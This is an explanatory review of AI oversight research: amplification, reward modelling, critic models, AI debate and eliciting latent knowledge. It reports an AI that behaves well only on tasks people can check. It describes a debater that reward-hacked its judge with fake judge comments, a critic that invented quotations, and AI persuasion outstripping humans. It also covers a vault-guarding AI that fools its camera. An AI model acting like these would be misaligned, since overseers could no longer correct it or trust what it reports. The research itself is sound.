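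2. She combines what she has learned into an answer to the original question.
3. The model trains on her combined answers until it can give answers like them directly, without the smaller questions.
4. She moves on to harder questions, with copies of the improved model to help her.

At first the model answers at random, so it learns only what the planner can work out alone, such as answers about a single page. Suppose she can combine ten answers at a time. Once the model can handle one page, she can answer questions about a ten-page chapter by asking it about each page. The model then learns to answer questions about whole chapters, so she can cover the ten-chapter report by asking about each chapter. Another round would cover a thousand pages. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the planner.

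To save the human judge's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict which questions she would ask and how she would combine the answers. The second model then produces the training data for the first.

The planner decides how to weigh construction costs against upkeep, and the model is supposed to pick up her values from the way she combines answers, so nobody has to write down what makes a transit system good. This part of the method relies on good outcomes being easier to judge than to specify. But the planner and her assistants must also do better together than one copy of the model does alone, because otherwise the model has nothing to learn from her.

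Hugh, the judge in Christiano's approval-directed proposal, had many imaginary assistants, whereas here training produces them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a person answering a question with access to a model M, and defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he hoped the overseer would always stay smarter than the AI in training. But by the end the person would do very little, and several copies of the AI would in effect oversee their own successor. The method would then depend on each copy still trying to do what the person wanted.

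### Five puzzles without a person

The 2018 experiments used five puzzles with known answers. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to find which item a given one reaches after as many as 63 moves. To find where an item leads after 12 moves, one can ask which item it reaches after six, and then which item that one reaches after six more. Each question about six moves splits into two about three, and the splitting continues until each question concerns a single move, which the rule gives directly.

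Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers. Amplification had no correct answers to the full questions, but it learned to solve the puzzles with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. It learned how to split up the questions by training on 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations, depending on the puzzle.

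A hand-written program gave those demonstrations, so no person had to split the questions. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real-world questions. The experiments did show that a model can keep improving by learning from a team of its own copies, provided somebody already knows how to divide the work.

### An assistant for the judge

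*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related method, recursive reward modelling, in which the assistants help a person evaluate results instead of producing them. People first train an agent on a task they can judge unaided, using a reward model as in the 2017 experiments. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on.

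"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. A person would need days to read each novel before rating it, so AI assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them.

Leike and colleagues stated two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn what its user wants accurately enough. In support, they pointed out that programs learn from labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs, although nobody has formally specified the difference. The second is that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". This is the checking–producing asymmetry, which the example of cats and dogs does not support.

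They gave several reasons for the second assumption. Writing an excellent research paper takes expertise and hard work, while peer reviewers assess papers routinely. Someone who judges only the outcome of a game doesn't have to work out which moves won it, because the learning algorithm does that. They also cited the common belief that P and NP differ.

The comparison with peer review shows that judging takes less work, but not that reviewers are usually right. The comparison with P and NP has the same weakness, because a person does the checking instead of a program.

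Leike and colleagues admitted that the assumption fails for questions with only a few possible answers. If a model replies "yes" to a hard question, checking the reply can take as much work as answering the question. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The later experiment by Wen and colleagues casts doubt on this, because its raters often accepted a convincing argument for a wrong answer about a story.

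The person also has to make sure somebody checks every aspect of the result. If no assistant looks for plagiarism, for instance, an agent could earn a high rating with stolen chapters. Leike and colleagues suggested training another agent to point out what a list of checks leaves out.

### Leike's case for easy evaluation

Jan Leike, who led work on alignment at OpenAI, later defended the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one, calling it "a really general principle" in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Confirming a bug in a program is much easier than finding it if someone has already named the line and supplied an input that triggers it. Similarly, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, and shoppers can tell which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one.

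He accepted that there are exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He said the important question was whether the principle fails for anything we care about. He claimed that it holds for academic research, including alignment research, which he wanted AI systems to help with.

Leike sorted tasks into levels. People can reliably judge a level-one task without help. To judge a level-two task, they need an assistant that has trained only on level-one tasks. Writing a large program might belong to level two, because a person can confirm each bug that an assistant finds. If proving a bug exists takes a complicated test, the test may also contain bugs, and the person needs another assistant to check it.

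In Leike's examples, a person can judge the result by checking the rules of the sport, their own taste as a shopper, or the input that makes the program fail. It is less obvious what they could check to decide whether an alignment proposal is sound. Confirming a bug is also much easier than confirming that no bugs remain, so even people who judged every reported flaw correctly would still rely on the assistant to report them all, and Leike acknowledged that an assistant might miss some.

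Leike was more worried about knowing when to trust the assistant. A capable system might understand better than people do which level a task belongs to. It could then behave well on tasks that people can check and do as it likes on the rest. He said he didn't really know how to deal with this. The wider dispute over his principle began in 2022.

### Summarising a book from its summaries

In an early test with people, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI researchers trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books. A fixed program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left.

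People trained the model at each stage by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. For both tasks they worked only from the text that the model had received, so someone at an upper stage read a few pages of summaries instead of a book of more than 100,000 words. Wu and colleagues estimated that each judgement or demonstration would have cost over 50 times as much if it had covered a whole book. They also found that people could compare two summaries three times as fast as they could write one.

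"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too new to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote a summary of it and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than the human ones. Many read like lists of events.

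Some mistakes came directly from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Anyone judging that summary against the passage alone might well have approved it.

### Questions that don't come apart

The misunderstood dance illustrates the main objection to amplification, that some judgements may not divide into parts a person can judge separately. Wu and colleagues gave two more examples. The importance of an early detail in a mystery may become clear only at the end, after the summaries have dropped it. Resentment between two characters may build through hints that are each too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a main theme of the book.

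Christiano and colleagues had replied to this kind of objection in 2018. They argued that splitting a question only has to help a little, even if it is inefficient. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one, the model can learn from them and the process can repeat. The copies can also work one after another, so a task that is hard to divide among people may still suit them. Human organisations often outperform individuals, even though their members have conflicting interests that copies trained only to solve the problem would lack. The finished model may also learn to treat the problem as a whole instead of splitting it.

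This is a good answer to the complaint that splitting is slow, but it doesn't help where splitting adds nothing, as seems to have happened in part of a recent experiment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini broke questions into subtasks and answered them. People could change any answer, and had to supply their own wherever the model's confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

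Compared with people working alone, this raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on factual questions that call for a search, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on very hard expert questions. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about instead of whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Like the resentment in the novel, deception may be visible only to somebody who has the whole conversation in mind. However, the evidence is thin, because they tested subtasks only on the questions where the model was least confident, which left about 30 or fewer from each deception set. The model also chose the subtasks, whereas in Christiano's scheme a person would choose them and might ask better questions.

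Even when a question can be split, small errors may accumulate. Suppose the planner's verdict rests on 100 answers about single pages, each 99% likely to be right, and a single wrong answer makes the verdict wrong. Her verdict will then be right only about 37% of the time. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when their summaries of whole books scored well below the summaries at any single stage. Training on every stage also worked no better than training on only the lower stages of the first part of each book.

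Leike and colleagues considered it an open question whether errors would accumulate, and suggested using groups of agents, or agents that look for one another's mistakes. If the planner puts each question to three copies of a model and takes the majority answer, and the copies err independently, each answer is 99.97% likely to be right and her verdict about 97%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if all three always do, the chance that her verdict is right falls back to 37%.

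### Critics that find flaws

A simpler way to help a judge is to leave the question whole and have a model point out possible flaws in the answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tried this with summaries of stories and articles, using models that are also now outdated. Some summaries were written by a model, some by people trying to write good ones, and some by people who deliberately included a subtle flaw. For each summary, one person looked for flaws alone and another saw eight criticisms written by a model.

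Readers with help found about 50% more flaws. To test whether they were accepting bad criticisms, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the criticisms. Readers with help had found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for those without. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms from readers with help valid, against 73% from readers without, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the others.

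In the same experiment, models could often detect that an answer was flawed but couldn't explain the flaw, which is of little help to a judge. This gap between detecting and explaining flaws didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

OpenAI researchers next trained CriticGPT, a model that criticises computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated criticisms of the altered programs, knowing which bugs a good critic should find. CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than experienced reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a program. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, the contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

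McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without the critic, a second rater substantially lowered the rating of only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

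CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer lists of problems contained more real bugs and more imaginary ones. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer false bugs than it did alone, but more than people working without it. The programs were short, and the researchers didn't test whether better reviews led to a better model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls these methods scalable oversight, and its literature review reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

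### Help that makes people agree with the machine

More recently, researchers have tested whether assistance helps people notice when the AI is wrong. How the assistant presents its findings seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI fact-checking assistant, and their accuracy improved. But people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

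The largest test so far appeared in October 2026. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or a model was lying. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. People could edit those answers and supply the rest.

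Overall, the majority verdict of three raters was right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. The gain came from questions that Gemini alone already got right. Gemini got about 37 of every 100 questions wrong, and raters answered about 13 of those correctly without help but only eight with it.

In another condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. On a set of questions about lying, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. The model's reasons had presumably made its preferred answer look more convincing, even though nothing on the screen marked it as preferred.

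The study compares conditions but does not establish that the help caused the differences between them. It also imitates amplification poorly, because in amplification a person would choose the subquestions. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues still found that unaided people and AI make different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78% of the questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The automatic methods they tried for choosing between the human and AI answers gained almost no accuracy on average.

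## 2018 onwards: debate before a weaker judge

An AI assistant that helps a judge can also mislead her, and she may not be able to tell. She might be safer with a second AI that is rewarded for exposing the first one's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. They arrived at the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

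### From demonstrating to pointing out flaws

Irving and colleagues ranked tasks by how much help people need to supervise them:

- People can demonstrate some tasks, such as sorting pictures, and a machine can copy them.
- They can't demonstrate others, such as the simulated robot's backflip, but can judge the result.
- Sometimes they can judge a result only after somebody has pointed out its flaws.
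- The criticism may itself be wrong, so people may need somebody to point out flaws in the criticism, then flaws in the reply, and so on.

In a debate, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge then picks one winner, based on which of them said the most true and useful things. The systems learn by debating copies of themselves, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. After training, users can take the opening answer without holding a debate.

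Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt certain about Bali after Bob's first answer, then equally certain about Alaska after Alice's objection, so her confidence is a poor reason to stop. The debate should end when one side has nothing left to say that could change her mind.

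Many other facts are relevant to the choice, but Alice and Bob discuss only the point they disagree on, which keeps the debate short. Irving and colleagues compared debate to Go, where the best move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, but a novice can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score.

The proposal depends on its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both players is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Neither of the two asymmetries discussed throughout this report implies this claim. Even if a judge finds every statement easier to check than to produce, a clever falsehood might still impress the judge more than the correct reply.

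### Counting primes by argument

Irving and colleagues used an analogy from computer science to show how much a debate could achieve in principle. They replaced the person with a fast program, H, which reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. If H answers a question *q* alone, it can handle the problems in P. If Alice may propose an answer *x* for H to check, it can handle those in NP. If Bob may then reply with *y*, H can settle any question of the form

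there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

In the holiday example, *x* is a destination, *y* is any rival destination, and H returns 1 if *x* is at least as good as *y*. H only compares two destinations. But Alice loses if Bob can name a better one, so if both play perfectly, she has to open with the best destination.

Each extra round takes H one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the question's size, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with polynomially growing memory, however long it takes. Specialists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

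One problem in PSPACE is counting the prime numbers up to some limit. The six primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue.

| Range | True count | Alice's claim | Her claims for the two halves | Half that Bob calls false |
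|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. The judge's only other task was to check that the halves added up. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob could not have named a false half. The method also works for much larger ranges, since a debate about the primes up to a trillion would take only about 40 rounds.

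The argument assumes that the judge's standard is correct. Whether 15 is prime is a matter of fact that H can check. The theorem shows how far two perfect players can extend what a correct judge can decide, but it doesn't show that a person can judge holidays correctly, let alone economic policy. Irving and colleagues described these results only as analogies and said that experiments were needed to show whether debate works with people.

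### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two computer players saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. Before each move, a player simulated 10,000 continuations and could see how the judge would react to each.

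| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar free to change digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the players name their digits before revealing any pixels accounted for most of the improvement with four pixels and about half of it with six. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. If the image was a 4, he could first make it look like a 9, then switch to a 7 if the honest player revealed a pixel that ruled out the 9. With the rule, he had to stick to the 9, so the honest player had only one lie to refute. The rule also meant that the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, but Irving and colleagues made up for this by trying all nine possible lies for each image and counting the image as a loss for the honest player if any of them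 worked.

Some lies still succeeded, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the players could reveal only pixels that contained ink. This rule stopped an honest player from disproving the 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a line. Some of the gain may have come simply from having a player who knew the answer choose half of the pixels.

A network that classifies digits can't show how people would judge a debate, because people have prior opinions, lose track of long arguments and respond to tone. The pixels were also always genuine, whereas a debater using words can make up evidence. Irving and colleagues built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with each debater allowed to reveal one pixel. They reported that lying was extremely difficult, but they had only played informally.

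### Judges who believe what they want to hear

Irving and colleagues gave almost as much space to reasons for doubt as to the proposal. They worried most about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because his reply may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't, and a short debate leaves no room to defend it. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to better judges, or training people to judge.

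Irving and colleagues also worried about arguments that the judge can't understand. Suppose two systems disagree about a proof thousands of pages long. They might narrow the dispute to one small logical step, full of words the judge has never seen. She could still check that the step follows from statements both sides accept. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they didn't know whether people could do this without missing a hidden flaw.

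Training could go wrong even with a good judge. Both players might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither was telling any. One of them could then start lying and win for a while. Irving and colleagues admitted that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous", but they thought it would be worse to reward both players whenever they seemed honest, because the players could then agree on a lie.

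### A mistake that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half of Alice's claim is false. Under the theory, the players have unlimited computing power, so he always knows. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described what happened when people debated questions, many about physics, in front of human judges.

Dishonest debaters quickly found tricks, such as saying something ambiguous and later claiming whichever meaning was more convenient. The researchers countered this with a form of cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't adjust its answer to fit what came later. Other rules dealt with evasion and with repeating the same question. But the researchers found no remedy for "obfuscated arguments", which are long and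 contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. Mathematicians can show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice wants to persuade the judge that it has no smaller prime factors. She picks a suitable number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and that it has none above X. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but he can't reliably tell which one unless he can factor the number.

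A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose two arguments each have 1,000 steps, and only one of them contains an error, in a single step. If the judge checks 20 steps of each at random, she has a 98% chance of finding no error in either. In both debates, one side says the argument is sound and the other insists that it contains an error that nobody can point to.

Barnes and Christiano thought the judge might learn to distrust any argument that depended on factoring a huge number, so they didn't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate. They were more concerned that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. To build one, a debater supports the false answer with a relevant, reasonable-sounding claim that has about an even chance of being true, then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. The debater doesn't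 need to know where the argument fails.

Their conclusion greatly reduced what debate could be expected to achieve. If the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only arguments that the debaters could have checked in full. In complexity theory terms, debate then drops from PSPACE to a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checking program that can use randomness. The judge can then do little more than she could by judging an answer and its supporting argument without a debate. The researchers believed that amplification had the same limit.

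The difficulty is greater with experts, because much of what they know doesn't come from arguments a layperson could follow. A physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because of intuitions built up over many similar problems. To win a debate, she would have to replace those intuitions with a long chain of elementary steps, and she may be no better than anyone else at finding an error in such a chain. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems, where a computation may be short in the form the AI uses but far too long to write out in a form people can judge.

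### New rules for the debaters

Theorists have since looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited resources can still win. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two main attempts, both by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In one, doubly-efficient debate (2023), the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, and a dishonest side gains nothing from having exponentially more. This improves on the 2018 theorem, but the honest side still needs an argument short enough to write out in steps that the judge can check.

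Prover–estimator debate (2025) addresses obfuscated arguments more directly, because Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she considers wrong, and the debate moves on to that claim. With RSA-2048, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a 50% chance of being true. Her conclusion requires both to be true, so she has to show that one of the estimates is too low, but she doesn't know which claim is true either.

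The new rules can make things harder for an honest Alice. Suppose she has a correct argument of 500 steps, all essential, and Bob rates each step 99% likely. If the steps are treated as independent, the whole argument has less than a 1% chance of being sound. The guarantee therefore assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on such small differences between estimates. Many long proofs seem to fail that condition, so the protocol is better at keeping the judge from accepting obfuscated false arguments than at helping her accept complicated correct ones.

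*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a newer protocol. Other theoretical work has examined the goals of training and how much effort judging takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how much of a debate transcript the judge must inspect and finds that very little can be enough, much as the judge in the prime-counting debate tests only one number for primality.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that a natural training goal for the debaters can fail. The goal is to minimise the number of rounds lost in the worst case. For the debater that responds to answers, the worst case is an opponent that is always right, so the responder loses every round whatever it does. A responder that catches every error therefore scores the same as one that catches none. In one example, the judge makes many mistakes if the debaters train this way, but few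 if they minimise regret, which is how much worse they do than they could have done.

### Tests with language models

Early experiments mostly tested whether debate helped a judge answer questions about a long story. Researchers usually compared it with consultancy, in which a single debater argues for one answer unopposed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates failed to help in tests by Parrish and colleagues in 2022. Michael and colleagues had better results in 2023, when only the debaters could read the story. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found similar gains with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate when the researchers made those debaters more persuasive.

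In these successful tests, the debaters could quote passages that the judge had never seen. Debate might have helped just by showing the judge the right passage, which is useful but doesn't show that a judge can evaluate reasoning beyond their own ability. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

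Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate does help in that harder situation. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged it. In three of the five pairs of strong and weak models they tested, judges scored about 7 to 16 points higher than under consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

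The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that nearly all the benefit came from a single criticism, and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The procedure therefore looks more like the earlier experiments with AI critics than like the long exchange of arguments that Irving and colleagues had in mind.

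### What happens when models train to win

The 2018 proposal called for debaters to learn from the judge's verdicts, and none of the results above show what happens when they do. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters this way raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge brought no such gain.

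*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. In one version, the model, called Alice, was trained to convince the judge. In another, a copy called Bob criticised Alice's solution before the judge decided, and was rewarded with the share of the judge's votes that Alice didn't receive.

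Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by inserting comments into her solutions that were made to look as if the judge had written them. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. Her rewards continued to rise while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The difference at the peak is small, but avoiding the later decline matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

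The researchers got these results only after restricting Bob. In early trials he wrote longer and longer criticisms, which impressed the judge, and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think current debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They report that this happened in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, where solutions became more accurate while the critic won by making spurious objections.

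Some of their other findings also count against the idea that lies are hard to sustain. When they weakened the judge further, Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply to him made the judge more reliable, but she began writing in capital letters and making accusations. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the ordinary judge of the correct verdict, whichever it was. He improved only slowly, even though another version of him had learned to recognise correct solutions well.

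So debate can protect a weak judge during training, at least in mathematics and with carefully chosen limits. The evidence doesn't yet cover questions where nobody can look up the answer, and where Kenton and colleagues expect that persuasive nonsense may be harder to detect.

### How people judge a debate

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people, each on one of ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two specific statements, then read an argument by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

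After a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy session it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate therefore helped people correct themselves, as Irving and colleagues had hoped. But guessing would give 50%, so even after the debate these judges were not very reliable. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident ones brought accuracy to 65.3%, which supports the 2018 suggestion of using more than one judge. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy further.

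The same debates had less predictable effects on language models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a false belief about the topic, it chose correctly 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. This looks like the belief bias that Irving and colleagues feared in people, though here the false belief came from the researchers' instructions.

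An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had the opposite result. It used claims about COVID-19 and judges with strong prior beliefs. After debates, language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The two studies used different topics, models and instructions, so we can't conclude from them that people are generally better or worse judges than models.

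The most worrying evidence about human judges comes from research on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' opinions on British policy in written conversations. AI moved opinions about 14 points more than a neutral chat did, on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give away part of a £1 bonus.

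The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and persuaders who made more claims generally changed more minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages about as short as a person's, sent about as slowly, it did no better than the coached debaters. Bob's long criticisms impressed an AI judge, so limiting length may help both human and AI judges.

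Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants whom the researchers contacted again. This would help little in a debate, where the system trains on the judge's verdict long before she has time to reconsider.

The participants in these experiments heard only one side, so the conversations were closer to consultancy than to debate, and many of the questions had no agreed right answer. But the participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". A judge like that needs an opponent to tell her which claims are false, though she may be just as bad at noticing when the opponent is lying.

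## 2021 onwards: eliciting latent knowledge when the judge cannot see what happened

In a debate, the judge learns about a hidden fault only if one of the AI systems points it out, which does not always happen. In 2017, people who judged a simulated robot by video approved a hand that only seemed to be grasping an object. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether a judge in that position could get the missing fact from the AI system itself.

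Latent knowledge is what a model represents internally about the world but doesn't show in its outputs. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of its work on eliciting this knowledge, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### A diamond and a camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building has a vast number of sensors and mechanisms for stopping thieves, and nobody knows how to operate them well enough by hand. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera.

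The AI uses a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People watch some of the forecasts and say whether the result looks good. A reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and the AI searches for the actions whose forecast the reward model scores highest.

People can follow a plan such as closing a door, but when a plan sets off hundreds of mechanisms in a precise order, they can't follow it and so judge it by the forecast. Such a plan might trap the thief, but it might also replace the diamond with a glass copy or put a picture in front of the lens, and the forecast would look just as good. The owner's standard, that the diamond is in the vault, is sound, but the camera no longer gives her the evidence she needs to apply it.

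Christiano and colleagues thought installing more sensors was sensible but didn't want to rely on it. A system that searches for plans that look good may also find plans that fool the extra sensors, so people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. Sending someone to look doesn't solve the problem either, because in the worst case the AI could incapacitate the visitor and write their report itself.

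The predictor offers another way to find out. It can forecast a perfect picture after a theft only if its calculations somehow reflect the tampering that produces the picture. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering. If the owner could ask whether the diamond was still there and get an honest "no", she could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

### Two reporters that get the same marks

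The reporter is the part of the network that would answer her. It receives the predictor's internal calculations and a question in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is only on questions that people can answer with confidence. For instance, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that people would understand everything it did and easily spot any attempt to block the camera. A reporter that learned to answer these questions might also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

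However, this training could produce either of two very different reporters. Let *z* be everything the predictor has computed, *v* the actions and video a person sees, and A the step from a person's beliefs to her answer to a question *q*.

- The direct translator converts *z* into human terms, using a translation T, and answers A(*q*, T(*z*)).
- The human simulator works out the conclusion H that a person would draw from *v*, and answers A(*q*, H(*v*)).

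In the four cases below, the owner asks whether the diamond is still in the vault.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | no | no |
| A robber tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | A photograph with visible tape | no | no |
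| A robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, unseen | What looks like the diamond | no | yes |

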